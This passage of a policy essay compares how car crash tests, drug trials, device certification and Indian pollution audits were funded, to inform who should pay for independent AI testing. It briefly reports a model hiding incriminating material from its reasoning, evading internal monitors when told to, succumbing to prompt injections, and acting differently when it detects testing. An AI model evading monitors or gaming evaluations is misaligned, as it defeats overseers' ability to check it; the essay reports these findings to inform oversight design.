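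The American ratings became less useful because they had succeeded. By 2004 most vehicles earned four or five stars, so carmakers had little left to gain, and the tests did not fully address newer dangers such as collisions between large and small vehicles. Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, told WardsAuto that NHTSA was held back by having to take its decisions through Congress. He was not a neutral judge, since he was comparing NHTSA with his own organisation. But AI tests go out of date much faster than crash tests, and a public payer that can't replace them quickly will end up buying tests that every model passes.

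### Crash tests funded by insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) runs a separate set of crash tests with money from car insurers. Three insurance associations, which represented 80 per cent of the American market, founded it in 1959. Paying as a group made sense, because an insurer that funded the tests alone would also have cut its rivals' claims. Drivers presumably provided some of the money through their premiums.

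Like NHTSA, IIHS buys its test cars from dealers. If a manufacturer requests a test outside the regular schedule, it reimburses IIHS for the vehicle, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. A manufacturer can therefore contribute to the cost of a test without funding the programme.

IIHS's *Who we are* reports that about half of vehicles rated marginal or poor in 1995 on the institute's original frontal test, in which part of the car's front hits a barrier. Virtually all have rated good since the 2013 model year. When ratings stopped separating good cars from bad ones, IIHS introduced harder tests. In 2012 it added one that concentrates the impact on a smaller part of the front, and most vehicles again did badly at first.

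Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that improvements in crashworthiness saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They compared death rates in cars rated good and cars rated lower, and calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had stayed at its initial level. They put the benefit at $538 billion, using the US government's value for preventing a death. Insurers contributed $600 million over the years, so the benefit was nearly 900 times the cost.

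That ratio is too high. The researchers work for IIHS, and they credit its tests with improvements that may partly have come from government standards and ratings. They separated drivers with and without seat belts and tried to allow for features such as airbags, but they did not adjust for drivers' age or the weight of the car. NHTSA's 2024 study of vehicle safety did not estimate the lives saved by each programme separately, except for the early years of the government tests, because other improvements happened at the same time. The $600 million also leaves out what carmakers spent on redesigning their cars. But even if the tests produced only 1 per cent of the estimated benefit, that would still be about nine times what the insurers paid.

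### How insurers helped to start Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers also helped to create Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and later stopped funding it. *Engineering Progress* (2016), UL's authorised history, begins with the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. Fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fair because of its miles of untried electrical wiring. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring, and then insured the fair, at least partly because of his work. Merrill then founded a testing laboratory with the backing of fire insurers and some makers of electrical equipment. In 1895 it carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 each.

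By Merrill's account, products changed here too. The laboratory criticised some of the standard fire sprinklers, and their manufacturers "began making the improvements indicated by the reports". This is much weaker evidence than the crash data because it comes from a founder's memory in an authorised history.

In 1917 UL separated financially from the national insurers' board and relied on fees from manufacturers, who paid even for the roughly half of products that failed. Manufacturers evidently still thought the fees worthwhile, because UL went from issuing 50 million safety labels a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923. The label helped to sell products, and insurers used it to judge risks. A tester may therefore need outside money only to get started, if customers or insurers come to value its results enough that makers will pay.

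### Could AI insurers pay for tests?

An insurer takes on only the losses its policy covers. In the $100 million example, a company that insures the developer takes on an average loss of $1 million. The other $9 million still falls on other people, so the insurer has no more reason than the developer to spend $3 million on a test. Car insurers have more reason to pay for tests, because together they pay for much of the damage from crashes. AI insurers could have a similar incentive only if liability law first made developers pay for more of the harm. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want insurers to cut premiums for companies that undergo credible outside tests, but think this will need strong liability laws.

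Insurance can also make a developer less careful, since someone else will pay for an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting their customers, setting conditions and charging more for riskier behaviour. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when these measures outweigh the moral hazard, and that this is most likely for disasters, where ordinary market pressure is weak and people tend to be overconfident.

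For now, many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI-related damage. CSIS cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers expressly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies may cover still others without mentioning AI.

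One reason for caution is that insurers have so little data. The sister organisation of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety collects claims data from companies with over 85 per cent of the American market for private car insurance. AI insurers have nothing comparable. Reinsurance News quotes analysts at Evercore ISI who saw no sign of insurance claims from harmful outputs by language models. Losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

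Testing could supply some of the missing information, and insurers have begun to use it on a small scale. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool itself. But that tool is a narrow product with a measurable error rate, and a general-purpose model can fail in many more ways.

More data would not stop many AI losses from happening at the same time. Car crashes are mostly independent, so an insurer with a million customers can predict its yearly bill quite well. But thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model. *The coverage gap* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure in a shared model that set off thousands of claims at once.

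Insurers therefore limit how much they cover. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Suppose a developer is liable for all the harm from the hypothetical flaw, which has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. An insurer with a $300 million limit would expect to pay $3 million, so it would only break even on a $3 million test that removed the danger completely.

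Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. The law would stop a developer from meeting the requirement just by insuring itself through a subsidiary. A shared insurer would have reason to fund test methods, because it would benefit whichever developer used them. There is a precedent in Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to form an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research.

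CSIS recommends that Congress also prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses, like the one it created for nuclear power in 1957. That would make private insurers more willing to offer cover, but an insurer that knows the government will pay for the worst disasters has less reason to test for them. Congress could deal with this by making the backstop conditional on testing. Lawmakers writing a payment rule today can't count on insurers to buy the tests, but they could require developers to show their test reports to any insurer they ask for cover.

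## Letting the developer fund and run its own tests, as drug companies do

If the developer pays for a test, the simplest rule is to let it run the test too. Drug approval works this way. The company designs, pays for and runs the trials, and a regulator judges the evidence and decides whether the company may sell the drug. Researchers have spent decades measuring how this arrangement affects the results.

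### How a drug reaches approval

In the United States, a company first studies a candidate drug in the laboratory and in animals. It then sends the findings and a plan for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can stop the trials if it thinks they are unsafe. Phase I trials use small groups to look at safety, dosage and side effects. Phases II and III use larger groups to find out whether the drug works and at what dose. The company often has a contractor run a trial, but it chooses and pays the contractor.

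The FDA bases an approval mainly on a few large trials, called pivotal trials. The company submits their results with its application and pays the FDA a user fee for the review. FDA scientists examine the evidence, working to a target date, and the agency decides whether the company may sell the drug and for which uses. After approval, researchers run Phase IV trials to look for long-term side effects and differences between groups of patients.

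### What pivotal trials cost

A typical pivotal trial costs about six times as much as the hypothetical $3 million test campaign. *From Signal to Certainty*, a 2026 article on trials for a chronic lung disease, gives a median of about $19 million, with the middle half of trials costing between $12 million and $33 million. Much of the spread comes from trial size, since a trial with 100 patients or fewer costs around $5.9 million and one with more than 1,000 can cost $77.2 million.

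In 2018, Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated the same median for drugs that the FDA had approved in 2015 and 2016. They entered each trial's features, such as the number of patients and the length of treatment, into a tool that the industry uses to budget trials. This method estimates what such a trial should cost, and company accounts might show a different amount.

Most approvals need more than one trial. *Participation of the elderly, women, and minorities in pivotal trials* counted 206 pivotal trials behind 92 approved uses of new drugs between 2011 and 2013, or 2.2 for each use. At $19 million per trial, the pivotal trials for one use cost very roughly $43 million. The FDA accepts a single pivotal trial where a second would be infeasible, as with rare diseases, or unethical, for example because the first has already shown that the drug saves lives.

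Drug companies also have to recover the cost of failed drugs from the successful ones. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* uses an estimate of 8.5 Phase I trials, 5.1 Phase II trials and 1.8 Phase III trials for every product approved. At the prices the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for trials, the failed candidates add about $75 million to the cost of each approval.

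A drug company can recover such sums over years of patent-protected sales, but AI developers have less time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, eleven weeks later. Phase III trials last 38 months on average, so a developer would replace its model several times before a test that long finished.

### What sponsorship does to results

The main evidence on sponsorship is a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. It covered 75 studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the treatment worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if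 50 in every 100 other trials found that a treatment worked, about 64 in every 100 industry-funded trials would.

An earlier version of the review, from 2012, found a similar ratio of 1.32 in 48 studies. According to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, one possible explanation was that some industry-funded trials drew conclusions their data did not justify. Standard measures of risk of bias did not differ between the two groups. The pattern is less clear in some fields. Of eleven studies of surgical research, five found a significant association with industry funding.

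These comparisons can't separate bias from good judgement. A company may pay for trials mainly of drugs it has strong reasons to believe in, while public funders take on the doubtful ones. Or the company may compare its drug with a weak competitor, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Any of these would raise the ratio, and checking whether the trial was properly randomised wouldn't reveal any of them. Similarly, an AI developer that pays for its own tests could run every one competently and still mislead people through its choice of tests.

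Bringing in some outside money may help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The published odds ratio of 2.9 makes the difference sound larger than it is. Trials with mixed funding may also be designed to answer different questions, so the money itself may not explain the gap.

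### What keeps company-run trials usable

Regulators would get a poor picture of a drug if they saw only what its maker published. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, gives the example of 74 antidepressant trials. Of the 38 with positive results, all but one appeared in journals. Of the 36 with negative results, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared as if they had been positive. A doctor reading the journals would have found 48 apparently positive trials and 3 negative ones, though the true split was nearly even. Researchers could discover this only because the FDA had records of all 74 trials.

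The FDA has several ways to check the company's own account. Before a pivotal trial starts, the company can ask the agency to agree to the protocol, the document that specifies whom the trial will enrol, what it will measure and how the company will analyse the data. Once the FDA agrees in writing, neither side can easily change its mind after seeing the results.

Companies must also enter most trials in a public register, which makes it harder to hide a failed trial. American law requires registration within 21 days of the first patient joining, and leading medical journals refuse to publish trials that were not registered before enrolment began. Registration lets outsiders see which results are missing, though it does not guarantee that the results appear.

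FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals and contractors involved and compare their records with what the company submitted. The agency also receives the data on each patient, so its statisticians can repeat the company's analysis or try another one. Outside researchers usually get much less. Of the 409 prominent trials, 359 had a full public protocol, but only 5 had made their data available to others.

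Publishing a protocol does not seem to be enough on its own. The sponsor got a favourable result in 90 per cent of the trials with a public protocol and 84 per cent of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A protocol is most useful to someone who also has the data and the power to refuse approval.

### The case for public trials

None of these safeguards can make a company run a trial it would rather avoid. Lewis, Reichman and So (2007) point out that nobody may compare two equivalent drugs or follow up a suspected side effect if the answer could hurt sales. They regard trial results as a public good and want the federal government to award testing contracts to scientists with no ties to drug companies, much as the NIH awards research grants. The money would come from a tax on the industry, general taxation or both. Companies would still pay a significant share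 of the cost, because otherwise they might submit marginal drugs for testing at public expense. The government would pay a larger share for the most promising drugs.

The economist Dean Baker developed the idea further in *Getting More for Less* (2008), proposing several independent testing companies on federal contracts of 8 to 12 years, at a total cost of about $20 billion a year. He started from two estimates of the drug industry's research spending in 2007, $22 billion and $52 billion, and assumed that about half went on clinical testing. At $14,000 per patient, $20 billion would pay for 1.4 million people in trials. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, would fund this by negotiating lower drug prices, which Baker thought could save it 40 to 60 per cent.

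One objection to a public programme is that it would waste money. Lewis and colleagues expect total costs to fall, because public testers could avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results. Baker also expects savings, from testing fewer near-copies of existing drugs. Nearly four in five new drugs approved between 1990 and 2004 offered no significant advance.

ALLHAT, a trial sponsored by the US government with some support from Pfizer, compared an old, cheap diuretic with newer blood pressure drugs and found that the newer ones were no better at preventing heart attacks. A company selling one of the newer drugs would have had little reason to run that comparison. *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure* reports that ALLHAT followed 42,000 patients over seven years for $120 million, or about $2,900 each. A conventional trial in 14,000 diabetic patients cost nearly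 $250 million, or almost $18,000 each, and 23 per cent of that went on monitoring. The comparison makes public funding look better than it should, because ALLHAT was the older trial and tested drugs already on the market, but it does suggest that a simple design saves a great deal of money.

Critics also ask who would choose which drugs to test, since an official might overlook a valuable one. Baker would leave the choice to the testing companies and give them overlapping fields, so that one could test a drug another had passed over. A drug company that disagreed with their choices could still pay for a private trial. This only partly answers the critics, because a testing company with a long federal contract loses little when it turns down a drug that would have worked.

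The worry about speed is harder to settle. Baker answers fears of government inefficiency by noting that private firms could do the work, as they do when the Defense Department orders weapons, but weapons programmes often run late. Britain's publicly funded RECOVERY trial is better evidence. It enrolled its first Covid patient in March 2020 and by June had shown that a cheap steroid saved lives, though it ran in an emergency and tested existing drugs. Lewis and colleagues would begin with pilot projects and measure their costs and benefits before expanding, and Baker (2016) also proposes a pilot.

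Public funding would not end selective reporting either. U4 notes that trials funded or run by public health bodies and universities are even less likely than company trials to report their results. The rule has to require publication of test results no matter who pays for the tests.

Parts of this case don't apply well to AI. Governments have no AI bill comparable to Medicare's drug bill, so they could not recover the cost of testing in the same way. Baker also sees no excuse for secrecy in drug testing, but publishing the full results of testing an AI model for biological weapons risks could help an attacker. Choosing what to test would be easier, though, because a public AI tester could test every model above a set level of capability that a developer wanted to release, without having to predict which products will succeed.

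### How developers' own tests compare

The nearest AI equivalent of a drug company's trial results is the system card, in which a developer reports its own testing. It resembles a drug application in some ways, but most of the safeguards on drug testing are either missing or voluntary.

| Drug safeguard | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed protocol | Risk thresholds that the developer sets for itself | Pass marks fixed before testing and agreed with an outsider |
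| Advance registration | None in the published cards | A dated list of planned tests |
| Inspection | Outside staff working at the developer's offices | A right of entry that does not depend on an invitation |
| Patient-level data | Scores and draft reports shared with some testers | Full records of test runs, including the bad ones |
| Regulator's decision | The developer's own judgement of the results | A decision-maker with no stake in the release |

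Developers do publish unwelcome findings. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reported that the model was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to try. OpenAI also included a test by Gray Swan, an outside company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Gray Swan used 1,810 prompt injections, or hidden instructions, and estimated that they succeeded in 8.5 per cent of scenarios when given 15 attempts at each, compared with 27.0 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

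The choice of comparison can distort AI results as it does drug results. One of OpenAI's own tests used a fixed set of hostile requests, written by programs told to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Those models refused fewer of the requests than the new one did, which OpenAI acknowledged was to be expected. The test therefore exaggerates how much safer the new model is. OpenAI did take one good precaution by drawing half the requests from an attacking program it had not used in training.

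AI developers' test protocols are weaker still. In a biology exercise for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biological risk threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with this conclusion but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed it. A drug trial's protocol would normally specify the equivalent result before the first patient enrolled.

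Inspection has improved quickly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people are involved and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Both companies grant access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

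Access to data varies by project. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR reviewed unredacted drafts of Anthropic's risk report, which is fairly close to how a drug regulator reviews a company's evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic. It had 10 business days of access to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary, a right drug companies don't have over the FDA's reviews, although METR signed off on the final text.

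A rule that copied only the drug industry's funding arrangement would leave out the safeguards that make that arrangement tolerable. Registration would be the cheapest to add. The developer would give a regulator a dated list of its planned tests, in confidence where publicity could help an attacker, and later account for each one. Access to the full records matters more, but someone would have to pay staff to read them.

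### Models that change and tests that go out of date

Patients buy the same compound that was tested in the trial, and the manufacturer needs FDA approval before making a major change. AI models, however, change before and after release. METR (2026) observed an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations 23 September, almost seven weeks before they appeared in November. OpenAI added information about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September 2026. Fifteen days later it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate card for updated versions of both.

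A model can also stay the same while its use changes. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. An agent that works unsupervised all day can do harm in ways that a chatbot can't. A drug company normally needs new trials to market an approved drug for a new disease.

Published results are not always final. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly. Anthropic added a list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. Most were trivial, but one concerned the description of a set of safeguards. Public change logs are good practice, and a rule could require them, but the public is already using the model by the time a correction appears.

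AI testers also lack settled methods like the randomised trials with control groups that drug regulators use. OpenAI dropped two of its prompt injection tests because recent models scored too well on them, and it warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports METR's estimate that an early version of the model could complete tasks at least 16 hours long half the time, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

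Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Patients in drug trials may likewise report different symptoms if they know which treatment they are getting, so researchers hide it from them. Hiding a test from an AI model is getting harder. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little idea of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

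Regulators would therefore have to agree a new protocol for each major AI release, rather than keep one in place for ten years, and decide which later changes call for more testing. A developer that updated its model four times a year and repeated the hypothetical campaign each time would spend another $12 million a year. It would be cheaper to make the developer report every update but repeat only the tests that the update could affect. The developer would still run a full campaign whenever the model gained dangerous abilities or lost a safeguard.

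## Choosing and paying the outside tester

A rule can require developers to use an outside tester but let them choose and pay that tester. The European Union has regulated medical devices this way since the 1990s.

### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

In the EU, makers of the lowest-risk medical devices can declare themselves that a product complies with the law. For riskier products such as implants, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess them. The maker can choose a notified body in any member state, as long as it is authorised to assess that kind of device. The maker then signs a contract, pays the fees and submits its design documents and quality system for assessment. National authorities supervise notified bodies but don't assign them to manufacturers.

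TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). It assessed PIP's paperwork and quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. In that time it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP was filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in the approved design. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that he had told staff to hide this from the inspectors. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

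Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was also at fault. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left liability towards patients to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

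It is hard to tell how much the payment arrangement contributed to the failure. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and an inspector chosen by a regulator would also have missed the fraud if it had only read documents and made announced visits. But a notified body that did more than the law required would have meant more expense and trouble for its clients, who could have moved to a less demanding competitor. EU law has since become stricter, though manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. These bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples, and a manufacturer can't apply to two of them at once for the same assessment.

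The United States uses outside reviewers more cautiously. Since the late 1990s, the FDA has accredited private organisations to review some low- and moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer picks a reviewer and agrees a fee with it, but the reviewer only makes a recommendation, and the FDA decides. A lenient reviewer is therefore less useful to the manufacturer than a lenient notified body would be. The disadvantage is duplicated work, because for years FDA staff routinely rechecked the outside reviews. A regulator that kept the final decision on releasing AI models would need staff who could recognise a weak test report.

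### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who picks and pays an outside inspector comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay an auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and sent a report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees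 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for these private audits. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
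- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

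Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

The old system produced very unreliable reports. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the legal limit, while back-checks found that 59 per cent were. The auditors' readings clustered between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Under the reform, the clustering shrank but did not disappear.

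| Airborne particles | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-checks just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. Under the reform the gap was about 5 points, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. Around 30 per cent of plants filed no report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison, but the gap still fell by 19 points after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plant that tended not to file. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants covered by the reform, so the reform changed how firms behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

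Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, the average reading at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the worst polluters. They probably did so because they had reason to fear what the regulator would do if accurate reports showed high pollution. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. Below 1.5 times the limit, the figure was under 10 per cent.

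### Which parts of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks each contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked its readings. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired. Neither random assignment nor back-checks would help much if the fee was too low to cover the cost of taking the readings.

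The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform costs an extra $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits, though these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does. The results persuaded the regulator to adopt a similar system. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the research, the regulator approved random allocation, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced the changes in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to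 which the four researchers belong, also reports that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment. A regulator can evidently adopt such rules outside an experiment. It is less certain that the rules will keep auditors honest for decades, since the people doing the rechecks might start to collude with the auditors.

The money in the central pool was raised for the study, not collected from the plants, so the experiment doesn't show whether an industry would willingly pay into such a pool. It is still good evidence for breaking the link between a company and its inspector.

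### A condition for honest reporting

A simple inequality captures most of these incentives. Suppose a tester has found a serious problem and is deciding whether to leave it out of the report. Let r be the chance that a bad report loses the client, and V the value of that client to the tester. Reporting the problem then costs the tester rV on average. Let q be the chance that someone catches the tester hiding the problem, and P the penalty if they do. Hiding it costs qP on average. Honest reporting pays when:

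qP ≥ rV

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer's business is worth $2 million to a tester and that an unfavourable report has a 50 per cent chance of ending the relationship. Such a report then costs the tester $1 million on average. If a tester that hides a problem has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty must reach $10 million to offset the gain from hiding it. Many testers could not pay that much, so threatening them with a larger fine would have little effect.

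Changing the other terms is more practical. Doubling the chance of detection to 20 per cent would halve the necessary penalty to $5 million. Central assignment, in which a regulator or fund chooses the tester, brings r close to zero because the developer can't replace a tester it dislikes. If r fell to 0.01, a penalty of $200,000 would be enough.

The penalty can also be the loss of accreditation, which would end all the tester's regulated work. Suppose that work provides all of its revenue. With q at 0.1 and r at 0.5, honesty is more profitable as long as no client provides more than 20 per cent of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues note that audit rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, but they doubt that such a low limit would work for AI, because there are so few frontier developers. A tester with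 four equal clients would get 25 per cent of its revenue from each, which is above the 20 per cent limit.

The inequality leaves some things out. Many testers care about safety and would report a serious problem even if it meant losing a client. Others may persuade themselves that an ambiguous result is harmless. A tester can also save money by skipping part of the work, as the auditors in Gujarat did, which gives it another reason to cheat. A fixed fee doesn't remove this temptation, so central assignment still needs back-checks.

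Back-checks are harder on AI models than on chimneys. A second tester could rerun a random sample of automated attacks and compare the results with the first tester's logs. This would expose made-up results if the developer had kept the exact version of the model tested. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version when their systems are overloaded, without telling the tester. If the second tester finds a jailbreak that the first one missed, the first may just have been less lucky or less skilled, so a fair penalty would depend on a pattern of misses or on evidence that the tester had not done the work it reported. Repeating a fifth of the hypothetical $3 million campaign would add about $600,000 if cost rose in proportion to the amount of testing.

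### Credits and access as payment

A tester that takes no cash from developers may still have a lot to lose. METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI's agents, but it relied on free credits, and worry about putting off other developers influenced some of its drafting. The value V should therefore include everything the developer can withdraw, such as API credits, early access to models, and any donations the tester attracts because it has that access. With r at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the penalty would have to be $5 million to offset the fear of losing just the $1 million of free credits in the invented campaign.

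Brundage and colleagues think that making payment independent of the results is not enough. A tester may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. Developers decide whether to take part, so testers have a reason to stay on good terms with them. A developer could also punish a tester without cutting off its access. Testers already run into usage limits. These may not be deliberate, but a developer could easily tighten them after a bad report and blame a shortage of computing power.

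Adan and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence in twelve African AI evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of it running any models. The researchers found that organisations that designed an evaluation without controlling the resources behind it were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because they counted the ability to continue without a provider's permission as part of independence. Even so, a rule protecting a tester's choice of methods would achieve little if the developer could end the tester's access the next day.

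A payment rule can treat credits much like cash. The developer would commit a fixed amount of usage to the regulator or pooled fund before anyone chose the tester. It could not withdraw or slow that usage until the tester delivered its final report. The right of access would belong to whichever tester the regulator or fund assigned. A tester could then publish a harsh report without putting its next assignment at risk.

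### Developer-pays and its alternatives

More of the largest American AI companies will soon pay for their own outside testing. Six have agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Their commitments are voluntary, and Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. That could help if the auditor reports to the committee instead of to the managers whose work it examines, but each company still hires its own auditor.

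Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund instead. Leading AI companies would contribute in proportion to their investment in general-purpose AI, and philanthropists could add to it. The fund would select and pay the testers. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Testers would need a record of red teaming and good security to qualify. The fund would rotate them after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and sanction companies that retaliated.

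Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. With a pooled fund, developers would no longer pay testers directly for testing, but a tester could still sell consulting services to the developers it tests unless the rule forbade it.

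Developers could put pressure on the fund through its income. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should provide the initial money. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked the test reports on its systems could stop paying. With five equal contributors, the fund would then lose a fifth of its income, and its managers might come to prefer gentler testers. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing their contributions in this way.

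The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* gives the federal government a larger role. A new clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits and help fund them from industry fees. The proposal's main weakness is that the fees would be opt-in, and the developers with the most to hide have the best reason to stay out. Joining would have to bring a benefit that developers could not easily do without. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments include audit requirements in their purchasing rules, which would give developers that sell to governments a strong reason to join.

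The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, starts from a different arrangement. Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work within a company for an extended period. The letter sets five conditions for them:

- They should be independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.
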